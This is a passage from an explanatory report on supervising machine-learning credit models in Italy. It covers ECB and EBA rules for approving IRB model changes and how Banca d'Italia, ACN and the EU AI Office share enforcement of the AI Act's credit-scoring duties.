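The ECB goes further than the EBA on several technical points. It requires that another party be able to rebuild the model exactly, so the bank has to store the seeds of its random number generators and sometimes the order of the training data. The ECB also warns about the common shortcut of training the sorting step on a set of borrowers and then using the same borrowers to calculate each grade's PD. With machine learning, this can make the PDs of apparently safe borrowers too low and those of apparently risky ones too high. The two errors do not cancel out in the capital formula, for the same reason that better sorting saves capital.

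Banks may use models that adjust themselves to new data if they justify the choice and monitor the results. They must prevent the model from making a material change automatically, and notice when small adjustments add up to a material change. These conditions are more specific than the EBA's 2023 answer, but requiring permission for larger adjustments removes part of the advantage of continuous learning.

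### Who approves such a model

The ECB approves IRB models and material changes to them at significant institutions, and Banca d'Italia does so at less significant ones. Small banks seldom need this approval, because most use the standard risk weights.

The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) proposed a narrower definition of a material change to a model. Supervisors had been spending so much time on requests for approval that they had too little left to investigate problems on their own initiative. Under the draft, banks would only have to notify supervisors of many changes that now need approval, such as adding a variable, unless the effect is large. The numerical limits are a fall in risk-weighted assets of 15% in the model's own portfolio or 1.5% across the group.

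The mortgage example, at 14%, is just below the first limit. It would exceed the second only in a group with less than about €23 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk. A large bank could therefore recalibrate its existing model to reach the lower PD without approval. If it instead replaced a regression with a random forest or a neural network, it would need approval whatever the effect on capital, because the EBA considers such models harder to interpret and challenge.

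A bank would also need approval for other changes that fundamentally alter how the model ranks borrowers. The bank would choose the measure and threshold for this test, so this is the part of the draft it could most easily apply leniently. The 2014 rules apply until the European Commission adopts the draft. A first move to machine learning generally needs approval under either version, because the ECB already expects banks to classify it as material.

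ECB approval has meanwhile become faster. Since 1 October 2026, under a procedure announced by the ECB (2026), a bank can usually start using a changed model shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's own control function must first confirm that the model complies with the rules. Until the ECB has examined the model on site, risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their previous level. In the example, required capital would at first fall by only €4 million, to €196.5 million, instead of by €28 million.

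The ECB no longer inspects every material change automatically, so a bank may wait some time for an inspection. The new procedure also relies more on the bank's own validators, whose machine-learning skills the 2023 consultation had identified as a weak point. For sensitive cases, the ECB can still require an inspection before the bank uses the model. A bank's first machine-learning model would be an obvious candidate, although the ECB has not said it will treat such models as sensitive.

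### Banca d'Italia's part

Banca d'Italia has a vote on the EBA's Board of Supervisors, but its contribution to the machine-learning work is undocumented. The EBA does not name any national supervisor in the 2023 report, so those who commented on property valuation may have included Italy's. The EBA says it prepared the 2026 draft "in close coordination with supervisory authorities", again without naming them. National experts also helped to develop the ECB's guide. Banca d'Italia may have shaped any of these texts or simply agreed to them.

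*Intelligenza artificiale nel credit scoring* (2022), by a group of Banca d'Italia staff, examined how some Italian lenders were using AI to score borrowers. *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning* (2019), a working paper by Mirko Moscatelli and three other Banca d'Italia economists, bears more directly on capital models. It compared machine learning with standard statistical models in predicting defaults by Italian companies. Machine learning did substantially better when only limited information was available, such as a company's accounts. The advantage shrank when the models also had confidential data on how the company was handling its credit, and it became negligible when the dataset was small.

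A bank with an IRB model normally has years of such data on its own customers. The paper did not study households, but if its result also holds for them, Italian banks may gain less from machine learning in their capital models than AFME's figures suggest.

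## How enforcement of the AI Act is shared

Banca d'Italia enforces the AI Act's duties on credit scoring at all Italian banks, including the large ones that the ECB supervises directly. It has only one vote among 27 in the prudential supervision of these large banks.

### From the EU's list to the Italian decree

The AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use in point 5(b) of Annex III, with an exception for fraud detection. Under Article 74(6), when a regulated financial institution markets or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the national authority that supervises the institution is also the market surveillance authority. A country can choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

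Article 20 of Law 132/2025, Italy's general law on AI, names two national AI authorities. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the general market surveillance authority. The law kept to the AI Act's default by leaving market surveillance of financial firms' high-risk systems to Banca d'Italia, Consob and the insurance supervisor IVASS.

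Legislative Decree 179/2026 then set out how these authorities work. It has been in force since 23 October 2026 and confirms the role of the three financial authorities, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. The government's explanatory report on the draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), assigns point 5(b) to Banca d'Italia and point 5(c), on life and health insurance, to IVASS. This appears to leave Consob with nothing to enforce until the EU extends the list.

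The Italian government's draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, also defines "financial institution", a term the AI Act leaves undefined. The definition includes non-bank lenders, payment firms and the Italian branches of banks from other EU countries. Banca d'Italia would therefore check credit scoring at many firms whose soundness the ECB or a foreign authority supervises.

### Why the ECB does not enforce the Act

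Article 74(6) refers to a national authority, so it does not cover the ECB. The underlying reason is that EU law gives the ECB only tasks of prudential supervision, as the European Central Bank (2026) explained in its March 2026 opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to simplify the AI Act. Market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking whether an AI system conforms to the Act, identifying breaches and penalising them. The ECB had already addressed this point in its 2021 opinion on the original AI Act proposal. Lawmakers could not simply have added the ECB to the Act's enforcers, because the EU treaty allows governments to give it only prudential supervisory tasks, and only by unanimous agreement.

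Under Article 74(7), national authorities that supervise banks in the SSM, such as Banca d'Italia, should report to the ECB without delay any market surveillance findings that could matter for its prudential work. For example, a scoring system trained on wrong income data may approve bad loans as well as reject good applicants.

No equally clear rule covers information going from the ECB to Banca d'Italia. This matters in practice because a bank can meet some of its AI Act duties by complying with similar duties in financial law, and at a large bank the Joint Supervisory Team knows best whether the bank's governance complies. The ECB says that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot review AI Act requirements and pursue breaches. Banca d'Italia has to do that, and the ECB may hold the evidence it needs.

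The ECB therefore asked lawmakers for an explicit legal basis to share supervisory information with market surveillance authorities when those authorities need it, and for a similar arrangement between them and national banking supervisors. In Italy, Banca d'Italia has both roles, so the rules may be unclear even within one institution. For example, a Banca d'Italia employee on a Joint Supervisory Team might notice that a scoring model treats some applicants unfairly and not know whether she may tell the colleagues who enforce the AI Act.

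Lawmakers do not appear to have granted the request. The Omnibus became law in July 2026, and none of its 47 explanatory recitals provides for the ECB to share information in this way. The Italian draft decree partly addressed this by requiring market surveillance authorities and financial supervisors to cooperate, including by exchanging relevant information, but an Italian decree can't release the ECB from its duty of secrecy under EU law.

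### What Banca d'Italia can do, and from when

The AI Act gives a market surveillance authority access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. The authority can order a firm to correct or withdraw a system. Under the draft Italian decree, authorities could also demand information from providers, inspect them remotely or on site (without notice if necessary), and impose the Act's fines. The final decree has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). That is three more than the draft, so some details may have changed.

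The Act's maximum fine for breaching the main high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The maximum for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

These checks matter more for credit scoring than for many other high-risk systems, because the provider assesses its own compliance and no outside body has to certify the system before use. Banca d'Italia may therefore be the first outsider to examine a scoring system for compliance with the Act, and only after the bank has started using it.

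Anyone who thinks a firm has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which for consumer credit scoring is Banca d'Italia. The authority takes complaints into account when deciding what to examine, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a loan or compensation. The Act also gives people a right to ask the bank what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

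Most of this enforcement cannot start yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The final dates, in the text on EUR-Lex, are as follows, together with the dates of two sets of duties that already apply:

| Duties | Apply from | Authority for an Italian bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | ACN |
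| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 | ACN, or the European Commission's AI Office for some bought-in systems |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Banca d'Italia |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Rarely relevant to a bank |

Banca d'Italia's role starts more than 13 months before the duties it is supposed to enforce.

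If a system was lawfully in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only after a significant change to its design. A bank could therefore put a new scoring model into service in November 2027, before the rules apply, and keep it outside them by leaving it largely unchanged. But banks adjust credit models regularly, and it is not clear whether re-estimating a model on new data counts as a significant change to its design.

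### Credit scoring, fraud detection and a chatbot

When a significant Italian bank uses AI to score consumers, detect fraud and answer customers, the ECB supervises all three systems for their effect on the bank's soundness. Enforcement of the AI Act, however, differs by system.

Banca d'Italia is the market surveillance authority for **consumer credit scoring**. From December 2027 it can ask a bank for the system's documents and logs, and it should pass on to the ECB any information that could matter for the bank's soundness. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents. Under the Omnibus, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. A body that suspects a bank's model of discriminating against foreign applicants can therefore get the technical file through Banca d'Italia.

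The division of work is less clear when the bank buys the system from a technology company. The draft decree gives Banca d'Italia authority over high-risk systems "used" in lending, whoever made them. The explanatory report instead describes systems that supervised firms themselves market or use, which suggests that ACN would deal with the technology company. The company would be responsible for a flaw in the training data and the bank for poor human oversight, so Banca d'Italia and ACN would probably have to work together on such a case.

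It is also uncertain how many scoring systems count as high-risk. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of variables. The European Central Bank wants the Act to exclude such models from the high-risk category when they are used on their own, because a small set of parameters fully explains their results and banking law already covers them. The argument is good on explainability but weaker on discrimination, because someone still has to check whether an easily understood model treats applicants unfairly, for example by penalising them for their postcode. An exclusion would also give banks a reason to keep using regression for consumer lending even where machine learning predicts better.

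**Fraud detection** is exempt from the high-risk category, so Banca d'Italia has no AI Act duties to enforce on it. ACN remains the general authority, for instance if the system involved a prohibited practice. The bank and the authorities would mostly share information about the system under other laws. For example, if the fraud filter fails badly enough to count as a major IT incident under DORA, the bank reports it to Banca d'Italia, which forwards the report to the ECB. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it would not cover credit scoring if the bank also used its fraud scores to decide how likely customers are to repay.

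A **customer chatbot** is normally not high-risk either, but the Act's transparency duties apply to it. Who enforces them depends on who made the chatbot. If the bank builds it on another company's general-purpose model, ACN supervises the bank as the chatbot's provider. If the bank buys a finished chatbot from the company that also developed the model, the AI Office supervises that company, and ACN still supervises the bank as deployer.

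The Omnibus extended the AI Office's powers. The Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems when the same company, or two companies in the same group, develop both the model and the system. It also has exclusive authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions, particularly for sectors with their own supervisors, probably protect Banca d'Italia's authority over credit scoring. National authorities that want the Office to act on a system under its exclusive authority ask through their country's single contact point, which in Italy is ACN. The Office then has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

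ACN does not supervise banks, so the duty in Article 74(7) to inform the ECB does not apply to it. The ECB asked lawmakers to extend the duty to authorities like ACN. Under the Italian draft, ACN and the financial authorities are to cooperate on financial firms' other AI systems, partly through written agreements. If ACN found that a bank's chatbot gave customers false information about their loans, it could tell Banca d'Italia through this cooperation, and Banca d'Italia could follow up under its customer protection powers.

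### One model for capital and for lending

The hardest case is a model that estimates consumers' probability of default both for the bank's capital requirement and for its lending decisions. The AI Act's exemption for capital calculation is in recital 58, while point 5(b) of Annex III makes credit scoring of individuals high-risk. The two uses are hard to separate because Article 144(1)(b) of the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) lets a bank use its own ratings to calculate capital only if they also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk.

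The CRR rule exists because a bank has a strong incentive to build a model that understates risk if the model affects only its capital requirement. If loan officers rely on the same ratings, the bank loses money when the ratings are wrong.

The more convincing reading of recital 58 is that it exempts the capital calculation, while the high-risk duties still apply to the use of the model in consumer lending. A bank could argue that the recital covers the whole model, since banking law requires its use in lending. However, a recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles and annexes, and point 5(b) has no exception for capital models. The bank's reading would also have the odd result that a rejected applicant had less protection at a large bank with an approved model than at a small bank that uses the standard risk weights, even if the two scoring systems were identical.

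On this reading, the ECB approves and supervises the model for capital purposes, while Banca d'Italia enforces the AI Act on its use in lending. The two authorities can require different changes to the same model. If Banca d'Italia finds that a variable for the applicant's district stands in for ethnic origin and orders the bank to remove it, the model may predict defaults less accurately. The bank also has to treat the removal as a change to its capital model, which may need the ECB's approval. Conversely, the ECB might require the bank to rebuild a weak model, and the new design could end the temporary exemption that the model has under the AI Act as an older system.

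Using separate models for capital and lending would reduce the problem, and the CRR doesn't require them to be identical. But the more they differ, the harder it is for a bank to show that its capital ratings influence its lending.

The ECB wants the two authorities to exchange information about such models but concedes that this would not fully resolve the conflict, which comes from the requirements themselves. It also expects that they will assess a model at different times, so a bank could satisfy Banca d'Italia one year and have to reopen the same questions with the ECB the next.

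### Whether the authorities overlap too much

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although combining the two sets of rules might take banks some effort. For 2026 and 2027 it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors, encourage cooperation between financial and market surveillance authorities, and contribute to the AI Office's work.

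The EBA's finding is compatible with the ECB's concern because the EBA compared legal texts, and two authorities can apply consistent texts to the same model in conflicting ways. For example, both sets of rules require good data, but one authority may look mainly at whether the data predict defaults and the other at whether they represent all groups of applicants fairly.

Critics of the Italian decree worry about the number of domestic authorities. According to P.Sol., in *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, leaving regulated sectors to their own supervisors creates potential overlaps. One could arise when a lender uses social media data to score people on their social behaviour. ACN is responsible if this amounts to prohibited social scoring, and Banca d'Italia if it is lawful but high-risk credit scoring, so someone has to examine the system before it is clear which authority should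 handle the case.

The government relies on a coordination committee in the Prime Minister's office and on agreements between the authorities. Under the draft, the agreements must ensure that the authorities share useful data promptly and completely, and must set up a rapid response to serious incidents. Banca d'Italia attends committee meetings on matters within its remit. The committee can also give common direction on the agreements and on guidelines, which matters because ACN and the financial authorities can each issue guidelines.

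This should help with routine cooperation but is less suited to disputes, because the draft gives the committee no power to decide which authority handles a case. The draft has a procedure for conflicts of competence between ACN and product safety authorities, such as those for machinery, in which the enterprise ministry convenes the authorities concerned. The procedure does not cover disputes between ACN and Banca d'Italia.

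In its April 2026 report with Banca d'Italia, the OECD recommends a more modest step, coordinated data collection. With a shared questionnaire, for instance, a bank would not have to describe the same scoring system differently to ACN and Banca d'Italia.

At EU level, the Omnibus also calls on the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations (Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea, *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744 del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio*, 2026, recital 4), but the recital does not create a procedure for doing so. The Italian committee cannot provide one for large banks, because it coordinates Italian authorities, which do not include the ECB.
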